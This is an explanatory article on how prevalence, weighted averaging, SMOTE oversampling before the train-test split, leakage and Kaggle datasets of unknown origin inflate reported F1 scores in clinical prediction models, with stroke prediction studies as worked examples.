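# High F1 scores in clinical prediction: how class imbalance and synthetic data inflate reported performance

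## How the F1 score works and why it depends on how common the disease is

The F1 score is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers use to grade a classifier, a rule or computer model that sorts cases into groups. In medicine, the groups are usually patients who have or will develop a condition and patients who do not. The score combines the share of the classifier's flags that are correct and the share of sick patients it flags. A score of 1 means the classifier flagged every sick patient and nobody else.

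Studies that predict stroke, heart disease or preterm birth from patient records often report F1 scores or accuracies above 0.9. An F1 score depends on how common the disease is as well as on the model. The same model can have an F1 score of 0.29 in one group of patients and 0.88 in another solely because the second group has a higher proportion of sick patients, even though it correctly classifies the same share of the sick and the same share of the healthy in both. This dependence on how common the disease is accounts for much of the inflation in published results.

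### From four counts to one number

The F1 calculation starts from the confusion matrix, a table of four counts. *The Toolbox for Rating Diagnostic Tests* (Zasada, Guzik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from breast imaging with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. In this example, radiologists grade the images from 1 to 5 on a scale called BI-RADS, and a grade of 4 or more counts as an alarm.

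| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 20 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 880 true negatives (TN) |

Recall, which doctors usually call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier flags (90 of 100, or 0.90). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it doesn't flag (880 of 900, or 0.98). Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (90 of 110, or 0.82). Recall uses only the left-hand column and specificity only the right-hand one. Precision uses the top row, which includes patients with and without the condition, so it depends on the prevalence, the share of patients in the group who have the condition (here 10%).

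Most models give each patient a predicted risk or some other score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold for flagging a patient. If the radiologists in the example lowered theirs from grade 4 to grade 3, recall could rise or stay the same but not fall, since every patient already flagged would remain flagged. Precision could rise or fall, but when few patients have the disease it generally falls, because most of the newly flagged patients are healthy (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023, *A Review of the F-Measure*). An F1 score therefore describes a model at one threshold, and researchers can search for the threshold that maximizes it.

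F1 itself is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the breast imaging example, this gives 180 / (180 + 20 + 10), or 0.86. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is 0.18, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall, or the reverse.

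The F1 formula does not include the fourth count, the true negatives. If 100,000 healthy women were added to the example and all were correctly left unflagged, accuracy (the share of all patients classified correctly) would rise from 0.97 to 0.9997, but F1 would stay at 0.86.

The F1 score also doesn't show which errors a model makes. Christen, Hand and Kirielle compare two classifiers on 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive. One has a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.65, the other a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.93, and both have an F1 of 0.77. If the positives were cancer patients, the first classifier would miss 105 of them and raise 12 false alarms, while the second would miss 20 and raise 148. Few oncologists would consider the two equally good. The general F-score formula has a weight, β, that can make recall count more than precision, but almost everyone leaves it at 1, according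 to *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025).

### Why researchers took it up for rare outcomes

F1 goes back to a 1979 book on document search by the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen. It ignores true negatives, which makes sense in document search because any query has a huge and often unknown number of irrelevant documents, and a search engine shouldn't get credit for leaving them out. The measure got its name in 1992, at a conference on extracting information from text, apparently because somebody mistook a different function F in van Rijsbergen's book for the definition. According to Christen and colleagues, medical researchers mostly used sensitivity and specificity, and adopted F1 only as data science methods spread into their field.

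The F1 score was attractive because accuracy fails under class imbalance, where one outcome is much more common than the other. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) describes a typical mammogram dataset in which 98% of the pixels are normal and 2% are abnormal. A rule that labels every pixel normal is 98% accurate but detects no abnormal pixels. Zasada and colleagues make the same point about a disease that affects 1% of patients, where a rule that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate but has a recall of 0. Both rules have an F1 score of 0 because neither produces a true positive.

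This argument is still standard. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, a statistical paper on F scores, cites a study of screening for trisomy (an extra chromosome) in pregnancy, in which standard screening had high accuracy despite poor recall because most pregnancies were unaffected. In its practice recommendations *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics strongly recommends F1 over accuracy whenever fewer than 40% of patients have the disease, because the F1 formula leaves out true negatives.

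This argument is sound against accuracy but weaker as a case for F1. A cancer test that correctly clears a healthy person spares them a biopsy, and F1 ignores that benefit. Christen and colleagues object that a measure without true negatives suits only problems where the negative class is of no interest, which is rarely true of patients. More importantly for reading published scores, F1 still depends on the mix of patients in the data, because its formula includes false positives, and their number grows with the number of healthy people tested.

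### What prevalence does to the score

Write p for prevalence, s for recall and c for specificity, and take a group of N patients. Of these, pN are sick. The classifier flags a share s of them, so TP = psN, and misses the rest, so FN = p(1 − s)N. Of the (1 − p)N healthy patients it wrongly flags a share 1 − c, so FP = (1 − p)(1 − c)N. Put these into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and N cancels:

F1 = 2ps / (2ps + p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − c)) = 2ps / (p(1 + s) + (1 − p)(1 − c))

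*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula, with the false positive rate in place of 1 − c. Prevalence enters the formula through precision, which is ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

The table shows how a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.80 performs when only the group of patients changes. The last column is for a rule that flags everyone.

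| Prevalence | Precision | F1 (recall and specificity 0.80) | F1 (everyone flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Among 1,000 patients at 5% prevalence, the classifier flags 40 of the 50 sick patients and 190 of the 950 healthy ones, so false alarms outnumber correct ones by almost five to one. At 90% prevalence, it flags 720 of the 900 sick patients and 20 of the 100 healthy ones, so only 20 of its 740 flags are false alarms. In both groups, it correctly classifies four out of five sick patients and four out of five healthy patients.

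The formula can also be used to find the recall and specificity needed to reach a given F1. If the two are equal, a classifier needs 0.90 on each for an F1 of 0.90 when half the group is sick. At 90% prevalence it needs only 0.83, but at 5% it needs 0.99. Very few clinical models reach 0.99 on both with real patients, so an F1 above 0.9 for a rare outcome is a good reason to check the methods section.

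Some studies now recalculate these measures for different prevalences. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for post-PCI exercise intolerance* describes a model that predicts exercise intolerance after a procedure to open the coronary arteries. At the same threshold, the model's simulated precision is 0.33 if 5% of patients have the problem and 0.80 if 30% do. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* describes software that recalculates F1 for every prevalence from 5% to 15%, because the share of blood samples that grow bacteria varies between hospitals.

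More often, researchers don't mention the shift. When an outcome is rare, they commonly keep every sick patient in their records and discard most of the healthy ones. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) accepts this for training data but objects to it for test data, because it makes precision and F1 higher than they will be in use. The paper proposes recomputing both with the real prevalence. A model with recall and specificity of 0.80 would have an F1 of 0.80 on a test set where half the patients have the disease, but 0.29 in a clinic where one in twenty do.

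That correction assumes that recall and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, which may not be true. A clinic with fewer sick patients may also see milder disease, which is harder to detect, or more patients without the disease whose other complaints resemble it. The formula accounts only for the arithmetic effect of the change in prevalence. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls a similar projection of precision from one dataset to another idealised for this kind of reason. The blood culture paper does not offer its recalculation as a substitute for external validation (testing the finished model on patients from another place, time or study).

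### The score for flagging everyone

A rule that flags every patient has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0. Put these into the formula and it shrinks to

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

which is 0.10 at 5% prevalence, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. Nobody needs a model for this, or even a look at the patient. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), proved that if a classifier gives every case the same score and so carries no information, flagging everyone is the choice that maximises expected F1. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), which works out baselines for many such measures, reaches the same answer for classifiers that disregard the data.

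The baseline for judging a published F1 score is therefore 2p / (1 + p). An F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set is no better than flagging everyone, while an F1 of 0.29 at 5% prevalence is about three times what flagging everyone would give. Above a prevalence of 75%, flagging everyone even scores higher than the classifier with recall and specificity of 0.80, although that classifier separates sick from healthy reasonably well and flagging everyone does not separate them at all.

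Chicco and Jurman construct a clinical example of this in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. Of 100 people, 91 are sick and 9 are healthy, and a classifier labels 90 of the sick and all 9 of the healthy as sick. Its F1 score is 0.95, although it recognises none of the healthy people. If "healthy" were the positive class, the class whose detection F1 measures, the score would be 0.

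The choice of positive class is a convention, but it has a large effect on the F1 score. The earlier classifier, with recall and specificity of 0.80, has an F1 of 0.29 in the group of 1,000 patients with 50 sick if the sick are the positive class. Its F1 rises to 0.88 if the healthy are the positive class, because they make up 95% of the group. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about how the model handles sick patients from a paper that reports "an F1 score of 0.88" without stating the class and the prevalence.

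### Averages over classes

Many papers avoid choosing a single positive class by computing F1 with each class in turn as the positive one, then averaging the scores in one of several ways.

Macro F1 is the plain mean of the per-class scores, so a class of 50 patients counts as much as a class of 950. Weighted F1 averages the same scores but weights each class by its size. Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and computes a single score from the totals. If every patient belongs to exactly one class and receives exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro F1 is identical to accuracy and has the same problems.

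*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) describes two different formulas that researchers call macro F1. One averages the per-class F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The second formula never gives a lower score than the first, and its score can be as much as 0.5 higher. The scores diverge when a classifier makes its errors mostly in one direction, which is likely with imbalanced data. The two formulas can also rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula.

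All of these scores are for the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are sick. The right-hand column shows the scores for a rule that flags nobody.

| Score | Recall and specificity 0.80 | Nobody flagged |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for the sick | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| F1 for the healthy | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Macro F1, mean of the F1 scores | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Macro F1, from averaged precision and recall | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Micro F1 (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
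| Weighted F1 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

A paper on a rare disease that reports only "F1" may mean weighted F1, which can be 0.93 for a rule that never detects a sick patient. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy and shows that an additional error can sometimes raise it. Macro F1 is more reliable, but it also changes with prevalence because it depends on precision. Opitz also examined 42 overview papers for language processing competitions and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their measure. One team of competitors had tuned its system for the wrong version of macro F1.

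### Training, testing and leakage

The prevalence that matters for F1 is the one in the test data. Researchers fit a model to one set of patients, the training set, and evaluate it on others, the test set, because a model can memorise the patients it has learned from. When there are too few patients to set many aside, they use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. They can then average the ten F1 scores or add up the counts from all ten parts and compute one score. The two methods give different results, especially when some parts contain hardly any sick patients. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* reports from an informal survey of dozens of articles that most did not say how they had calculated F1, and that some common choices bias the result.

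Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training, which makes the test too easy. In an obvious case, the same patient has records in both the training and test data. Subtler leakage occurs when researchers prepare the data before splitting it, for instance by choosing the most predictive measurements using all patients, including those in the test set. Trying many settings and reporting the one that scores best on the test data has a similar effect. The safe order is to split the data first, then make every later choice using only the training patients.

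### Oversampling and SMOTE

One preparatory step causes particular trouble with rare diseases. A model that learns from 50 sick and 950 healthy patients can do well by its own training criterion while it neglects the 50. Oversampling adds copies or artificial examples of the rarer class until the classes are closer in size. Plain copies tempt some models, decision trees among them, into narrow rules that fit only the copied patients, and Chawla and colleagues designed SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, to avoid that. It takes a real case x_i of the rarer class, looks up its nearest neighbours in the same class (five by default), picks one of them, x_j, at random, and places a new case somewhere on the straight line between the two:

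x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ a random number between 0 and 1

Suppose one stroke patient is 60 years old with a systolic blood pressure of 150, and a similar patient is 70 with a pressure of 170. With λ = 0.3, the artificial patient is 63 with a pressure of 156. The algorithm labels this record as a stroke patient, although it doesn't come from a real person.

Oversampling does not distort the test if researchers split the data first and add artificial patients only to the training set. If they oversample before splitting, an artificial patient in the training set may closely resemble a real one in the test set, so the model has in effect been trained on some of the test data. If artificial patients also end up in the test set, they raise its prevalence, typically to 50%. The F1 of the classifier with recall and specificity of 0.80 then rises from 0.29 to 0.80, although the classifier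 has not improved. The baseline F1 from flagging everyone also rises, from 0.10 to 0.67, but papers seldom report it.

Both mistakes are common. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) read the full text of 110 studies, drawn at random from medicine and other fields, that applied such resampling to a practical problem. Researchers resampled the whole dataset before splitting it in 46 studies, stated that they resampled only the training data in 41, and did not say in 23. After weighting for the growth of the literature, an estimated 37% of such studies have this leak. In a separate count, 46 studies published scores from resampled test data.

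### Ranking patients and predicting their risk

Studies often report F1 alongside AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC always compares one patient from each group, it does not change with prevalence, and it needs no threshold. For the same reason, it does not show how many false alarms a clinic would face. A model for a rare disease can have a high AUROC but a precision of only 0.10.

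Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model assigns a 20% risk to each of 500 patients, about 100 of them should turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If all of its predicted risks were divided by ten, AUROC would not change because the patients would stay in the same order, but a patient whose real risk is 20% would be given a risk of 2%. F1 does not measure calibration either, because the score does not depend on how far above the threshold a patient's predicted risk is.

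Intharah and colleagues compared models trained with and without SMOTE, an oversampling method, in 636 combinations of dataset and learning method. SMOTE gave the higher F1 in 62% of them and the higher AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, in just under 50%. Much of the gain in F1 therefore seems to come from a change in how readily the models flag patients, which adjusting the threshold would also have produced. Of the 110 applied studies they read, 92 reported accuracy, 48 reported AUROC, and 2 assessed calibration.

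## Stroke prediction: 95% accuracy with poor recall

*Evaluating machine learning models for stroke prediction based on clinical variables* (Akinwumi, Ojo and colleagues, September 2025) compared five learning methods on 5,110 patient records and reported an accuracy of 95.11% and an AUROC of 0.836. Both figures come from a logistic regression model that flagged none of the 1,022 patients in the test set, although 50 of them had had a stroke. Its accuracy is therefore just the share of test patients who had not had a stroke (972 of 1,022). The authors acknowledge in their abstract that all five models had poor recall, and they print every confusion matrix, so readers can check this calculation.

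### The records

The paper uses the Stroke Prediction Dataset, which the user fedesoriano posted on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. It links to the Kaggle page and reports the same counts, 249 patients with a stroke (4.9%) and 4,861 without. Each record has an identification number, ten predictors and a yes-or-no entry for stroke. The predictors are age, sex, hypertension, heart disease, average glucose, body mass index (BMI), smoking status, marital status, type of work, and urban or rural residence. BMI is missing for 201 patients, and smoking status is "unknown" for 30%.

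Strokes are uncommon even in the groups at highest risk. *Predicting Stroke Risk Using Machine Learning* (Sutcu, Jouda and colleagues, 2025) reports 66 strokes among 498 patients with hypertension (13%) and 47 among 276 with heart disease (17%). In each case, the rate among patients without the condition was about 4%. Because even the higher rates are far below 50%, a model that flags only patients whose predicted risk exceeds 50%, the default in most software, will flag very few.

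The dataset also has no dates or follow-up, as Sutcu and colleagues point out. Models trained on it therefore learn which patients have a stroke on record rather than who will have one. Papers disagree about who the patients were. Akinwumi and colleagues call them a community sample, while *A comprehensive explainable AI approach for enhancing transparency and interpretability* describes the same records as inpatient data.

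### What the five models did

Akinwumi and colleagues filled in missing BMI values with the mean, trained on 80% of the records, and kept 20% for testing. They report that they oversampled the training data by copying stroke patients' records, to avoid the artificial records SMOTE creates. Their accuracies are averages from five-fold cross-validation, while their confusion matrices cover the 1,022 test patients.

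The paper's results table lists the four confusion-matrix counts, the accuracy and the AUROC for each model. It omits precision, recall and F1 for both classes, although the methods section lists F1 among the measures. The F1 scores below are calculated from the counts.

| Model | Strokes found (of 50) | False alarms (of 972) | AUROC | F1, stroke | F1, no stroke | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
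| Logistic regression | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Support vector machine | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.974 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Gradient boosting | 1 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.973 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 1 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.974 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Rule that never flags | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.49 | 0.93 |

The last row is a rule that calls every patient stroke-free. It is right about 972 of 1,022 patients, so its accuracy is 95.11%. If "no stroke" is the positive class, the rule has 972 true positives, 50 false positives (the missed strokes) and no false negatives:

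F1 for no stroke = 2 × 972 / (2 × 972 + 50) = 0.975

F1 for stroke is 0, which brings macro F1 down to 0.49. Weighted F1 stays high:

Weighted F1 = (972 × 0.975 + 50 × 0) / 1,022 = 0.93

On the test set, logistic regression and the support vector machine made the same decisions as the rule of never flagging anyone. That rule would score 95.13% on the full dataset, slightly more than the cross-validated accuracy of any of the five models, which range from 94.18% to 95.12%. The abstract also gives gradient boosting an accuracy of 95.11%, but the results table lists 94.9%.

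Gradient boosting and k-nearest neighbours each found one stroke. Each had an F1 of 0.04, lower than the 0.09 that flagging all 1,022 patients would give. Akinwumi and colleagues call the accuracies excellent and conclude that gradient boosting has "better safety implications" than logistic regression, based on a difference of one patient. They do not claim a high F1, but they could have reported 0.93 by using a weighted average.

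### Why a model with an AUROC of 0.84 found nobody

With an AUROC of 0.84, logistic regression ranked the patients far better than chance, but none of the test patients' risks passed the threshold.

Akinwumi and colleagues blame the poor recall on the rarity of stroke, the small number of patients with hypertension or heart disease, and the lack of data on severity and timing. They conclude that oversampling was not enough. A later study, *Assessing the Impact of Data Source Heterogeneity* (Shaabeth and Lafta, 2026), makes another explanation more likely. It also trained logistic regression on 5,110 Kaggle stroke records, and applied SMOTE only to the training part of each cross-validation fold. The model had the same AUROC, 0.84, but a recall of 0.78, with a precision of 0.14, an F1 for stroke of 0.23 and an accuracy of 75%. Shaabeth and Lafta report that recall was near zero without SMOTE.

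The counts in the 2025 study therefore look like those of models trained on data with the original 5% stroke rate, despite the oversampling it describes. The published tables don't contain enough information to confirm or rule this out. Either way, lowering the threshold would have caught many of the missed strokes without any new data, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

Shaabeth and Lafta's other results need more caution. Their random forest has an F1 of 0.90 and an AUROC of 1.00, far above their logistic regression and support vector machine. For the Kaggle data, they cite a dataset titled "Synthetic stroke prediction dataset". The F1 of a model trained on the Kaggle records fell from 0.89 to 0.00 when they tested it on patients from a US health survey.

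### Do weighted averages give a fair summary?

The argument for weighted F1 is that it reflects the actual mix of patients. If 95% of the people a clinic sees will not have a stroke, most of the model's decisions concern them, and a summary should reflect that. Macro F1 is unstable when one class is small. Gradient boosting found one stroke and raised four false alarms, yet its macro F1 was almost 0.02 higher than that of the rule that never flags anyone, while its weighted F1 was barely different.

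Weighted F1 is reasonable when the classes matter about equally and none is tiny. It fails here because all six rows of the table score 0.93, whether the model found one stroke or none. It also ranks a useful model below one that finds no strokes. With the recall and precision of Shaabeth and Lafta's logistic regression, the useful model would find about 39 strokes among the same 1,022 patients and raise about 245 false alarms.

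| | Strokes found | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | F1, stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that never flags | 0 of 50 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Logistic regression with SMOTE in training | 39 of 50 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The rule that never flags a stroke scores higher than the model on accuracy and weighted F1, but lower on macro F1 and the F1 for stroke. The model raises about six false alarms for every stroke it finds, so it is the better choice if missing a stroke is more than about six times as bad as a needless follow-up. Akinwumi and colleagues write that missed strokes matter more than false alarms. Weighted F1 does not reflect that judgement, because it weights each class by its size and so gives patients less weight the rarer their disease is.

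### Higher scores from the same records

Other papers report recall and F1 above 0.8, or even above 0.9, for the same dataset. In the two examples here, about half of the test patients had a stroke.

Chakraborty, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *OptiSelect and EnShap*, report an accuracy of 92.39% for a combination of several models. They used SMOTE to raise the number of stroke records from 249 to 4,861, matching the number without stroke, and describe the result as a "more representative sample for training and evaluation". They disclose this balancing in the paper but not in the abstract. The test set for the k-nearest neighbours model had 971 stroke records, of which at least 722 were synthetic, since the whole dataset has only 249 real ones. The model correctly identified 814 of the 971 and wrongly flagged 170 of the 997 records without stroke, which gives an F1 of 0.83 for the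 stroke class alone.

*Unlocking stroke prediction* (Sahriar, Akther and colleagues, 2024) reports a recall of 95.40%, a precision of 94.43% and an F1 of 94.91% for its best model, which also combines several others. The paper describes using SMOTE to create a dataset of 3,075 stroke and 3,075 non-stroke records, then splitting it 70/30. Splitting after SMOTE also lets information leak from the test data into training. At least 2,826 of the 3,075 stroke records must be artificial. The paper does not state whether the test set was balanced or name an averaging method, but both can be inferred from the scores.

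The scores cannot be weighted averages, because weighted recall always equals accuracy, and here the accuracy is 94.89%. With two classes of equal size, macro recall equals accuracy too. That leaves the score for a single class, presumably stroke. The share of stroke patients in the test set then follows from the errors. If p is that share, P the precision and R the recall, missed strokes make up p(1 − R) of all patients and false alarms pR(1/P − 1), so

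1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)]

The published numbers imply that 50% of the test patients had had a stroke. If the share had been 4.9%, the same precision and recall would have meant an accuracy of 99.5%.

The table compares these results with three from tests on data with the original class balance. Sutcu and colleagues did not rebalance the data at all, and their recall of 0.08 is calculated from their reported precision and F1. The last column keeps each model's recall and specificity but sets the share of stroke patients to the real 4.9%.

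| Study and model | Stroke patients in test set | Accuracy | Recall | F1, stroke | F1 at 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akinwumi and colleagues, logistic regression | 4.9% | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sutcu and colleagues, XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) | about 5% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Shaabeth and Lafta, logistic regression | about 5% | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, k-nearest neighbours | 49% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
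| Sahriar and colleagues, combined model | 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

The 0.33 and 0.63 are probably still too high, because they are based on the assumption that the models would detect real stroke patients as easily as artificial ones. The models in the first and last rows have the same accuracy, but one detected no strokes and the other detected 95% of those in its test. On a balanced test, a model that never flagged anyone would have an accuracy of only 0.50.

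Sutcu and colleagues also show that accuracy can rise while recall falls. When they cut their XGBoost model from all the predictors to the best three, accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.940 and recall fell to 0.011. Their highest recall was 0.404, from naive Bayes, a simple probability model.

### What the reviews record

Reviews of this literature mostly rank models by accuracy. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* (Asadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 20 studies, ten of which used Kaggle data. Accuracy was a main measure in 17 of the 20, and the reviewers treat higher accuracy as a sign of a better algorithm. Their table of each study's best model has no recall for 3 studies, no precision for 7 and no specificity for 12, including nine of the ten that used Kaggle data. Some of the missing values may be in the original papers. The table also doesn't show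 whether an F1 score is for stroke patients or an average over both classes.

The reviewers' table gives accuracy, precision and recall for five studies that used the 5,110 records. For four of them, the equation gives a p between 0.49 and 0.51, which suggests that they too tested on balanced data. The fifth study's rounded scores are too inconsistent to tell. Only three of the 20 studies mention data leakage.

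*Machine learning techniques for stroke prediction* (Soladoye, Aderinto and colleagues, 2025), a larger review of 58 studies, reports accuracies of 90.4% to 97.8% for the best methods of predicting whether a stroke occurs. A rule that never flags anyone would have an accuracy in that range on the Kaggle records.

Akinwumi and colleagues say accuracies in the field rose from around 80% to above 90% within five years, and credit much of the rise to better data preparation, including SMOTE. In studies where SMOTE's artificial patients reached the test set, part of that rise came from an easier test. New papers still compare their results with such scores. *An ML-based Framework for Early Cerebral Stroke Prediction using Clinical Data*, from September 2026, lists seven earlier results on Kaggle stroke data, from 90% to 99%. It gives each as a single percentage under the heading "Performance",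 without recall.

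## Stroke and diabetes records on Kaggle with no known source

Researchers have trained more than a hundred published stroke prediction models on the same Kaggle table of 5,110 records, and nobody has been able to show that its patients are real. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined that table and a larger one on diabetes. They found no information on when, where, why or how the records were collected, and concluded that neither table should inform research or practice.

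Using records of unknown origin is a more basic fault than rebalancing a test set. A reader who knows the real prevalence can partly correct an F1 score from a rebalanced test set, but cannot do this for records of unknown origin, because nobody knows which patients, if any, the score describes.

### Zero out of nine

Alexander Gibson, a PhD student at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, came across the tables on Kaggle while looking for data for a thesis on clinical prediction models. Google has owned Kaggle since 2017, and the site had 28.5 million registered users by the end of 2025, according to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, a history of shared medical data. Users upload the datasets and write their own descriptions. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that Gibson tried to find out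 where the medical datasets came from and found "no information at all".

Gibson and the statisticians Nicole White, Gary Collins and Adrian Barnett then picked two large tables that had no clear origin but appeared in many peer-reviewed papers. They chose the tables for those reasons, so the results don't measure how common such tables are on Kaggle.

The stroke and diabetes tables both scored 0 out of 9 on the TRIPOD+AI items that cover data provenance, according to a statement from QUT (2026). TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist for prediction models, and data provenance is the record of when, where, why and how people collected the data, and from whom.

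According to *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности* (Хусаинов, 2026), a news report on the full paper, the person who posted the stroke table wrote that its source was confidential and that people should use it for teaching, not research. The person who posted the diabetes table described it as electronic health records from several healthcare providers but declined to name them. Some laboratory values have no units. The stroke table doesn't separate strokes caused by a blocked vessel from those caused by bleeding, and the diabetes table mixes type 1 with type 2, which have different causes and treatments.

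Researchers in other fields routinely meet this nine-item standard. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 review, applied TRIPOD+AI to 36 studies and found that nearly all reported their data sources, dates, settings and rules for including patients.

A checklist measures only documentation, though, so real hospital records would score 0 if their documentation were lost, and an invented table could score 9 if its history were invented too. Gibson and colleagues therefore also examined the values in the data.

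### Oddities in the values

Only 0.3% of the values in the stroke table are missing, nearly all of them in the body mass index column. Hospital records usually have missing values in many columns, because doctors don't order every test for every patient. Khusainov also reports that the distribution of glucose changes abruptly after a certain group of identification numbers, and that ages stop at 82.

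The near-absence of missing values is weaker evidence than it first appears, because smoking status is "unknown" for 30% of the patients and the table stores this as a separate category. Counting those entries as missing would raise the share of missing values from 0.3% to just under 3%, although they would all still be in two of the twelve columns. The other oddities could have innocent causes too. Someone may have capped the ages to protect privacy, or merged records from two clinics that measured glucose differently. The table's description mentions neither.

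The diabetes table has exactly 100,000 records, and 6,939 of them are exact duplicates. Almost 30,000 of the supposed patients have a body mass index between 27 and 28. Khusainov counts only 18 distinct combinations of blood glucose and HbA1c (a measure of average glucose over two to three months). Laboratory tests of 100,000 people would normally produce many more. Gibson and colleagues considered these distributions biologically implausible.

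Careless handling of real data could also explain part of this. If someone filled in missing values with an average, as Akinwumi and colleagues did with the stroke table, thousands of patients would have the same body mass index. When the columns hold so few distinct values, two people can easily have identical rows. Both explanations assume that somebody altered the records without saying so, which would be reason enough not to test a clinical model on them.

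The authors could not verify that either table is authentic, but none of this proves fabrication. Their wording also became more cautious. The abstract of their preprint, which Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026) quoted in May, called the datasets "likely to be simulated or fabricated". The abstract in *BMC Medicine* omits that phrase. Whether the data are fabricated or only unverified matters little for interpreting an F1 score, because a claim about patients needs evidence that the records came from real people.

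### What a score on such records can mean

How far these faults inflate an F1 score is a matter of reasoning here, not of measurement. Two mechanisms are worth working through.

The first is a table whose labels came from a rule. Suppose someone generated 10,000 records, labelled as stroke the 500 with the highest combination of age and glucose, and then flipped 1% of the labels at random to make the table look natural. That changes 5 of the 500 stroke labels and 95 of the other 9,500. A model that recovers the rule exactly will flag the original 500 and be right about 495 of them, and it will miss the 95 others that now carry a stroke label:

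F1 = 2 × 495 / (2 × 495 + 5 + 95) = 0.91

This score would be excellent for a rare outcome, but it would measure only how well the learning method reconstructed the formula that generated the labels, and would provide no information about stroke. The flipped labels limit the score to 0.91. Without them, it could reach 1.00.

The stroke table doesn't seem to come from such a simple rule, since Shaabeth and Lafta's logistic regression had an F1 of only 0.23 on it. But the table could still be synthetic, because no model would score well if a generator drew strokes at random with a higher chance for older patients. Familiar risk factors don't show that the records are real either, since anyone who knows that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke can write a program that reproduces the stroke rates in the Kaggle table.

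Duplicated rows also raise scores through data leakage. One copy of a row can land in the training set and the other in the test set, even if the researchers split the data before doing anything else.

How much the repetition matters depends on the number of copies. Suppose each of the 6,939 repeated rows in the diabetes table has one identical copy, and researchers set aside a random 20% of the table for testing. About 1,390 of the 20,000 test rows will have a copy, and for about 1,110 of them, or 5.6% of the test set, that copy will be in the training set.

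If this share is d and the model gets all of these rows right, its recall rises from s to s + d(1 − s) and its specificity from c to c + d(1 − c). The table shows the results for a classifier whose recall and specificity on new patients are both 0.80.

| Test rows with a twin in training | Apparent recall and specificity | F1 at 5% prevalence | F1 at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
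| 5.6% | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

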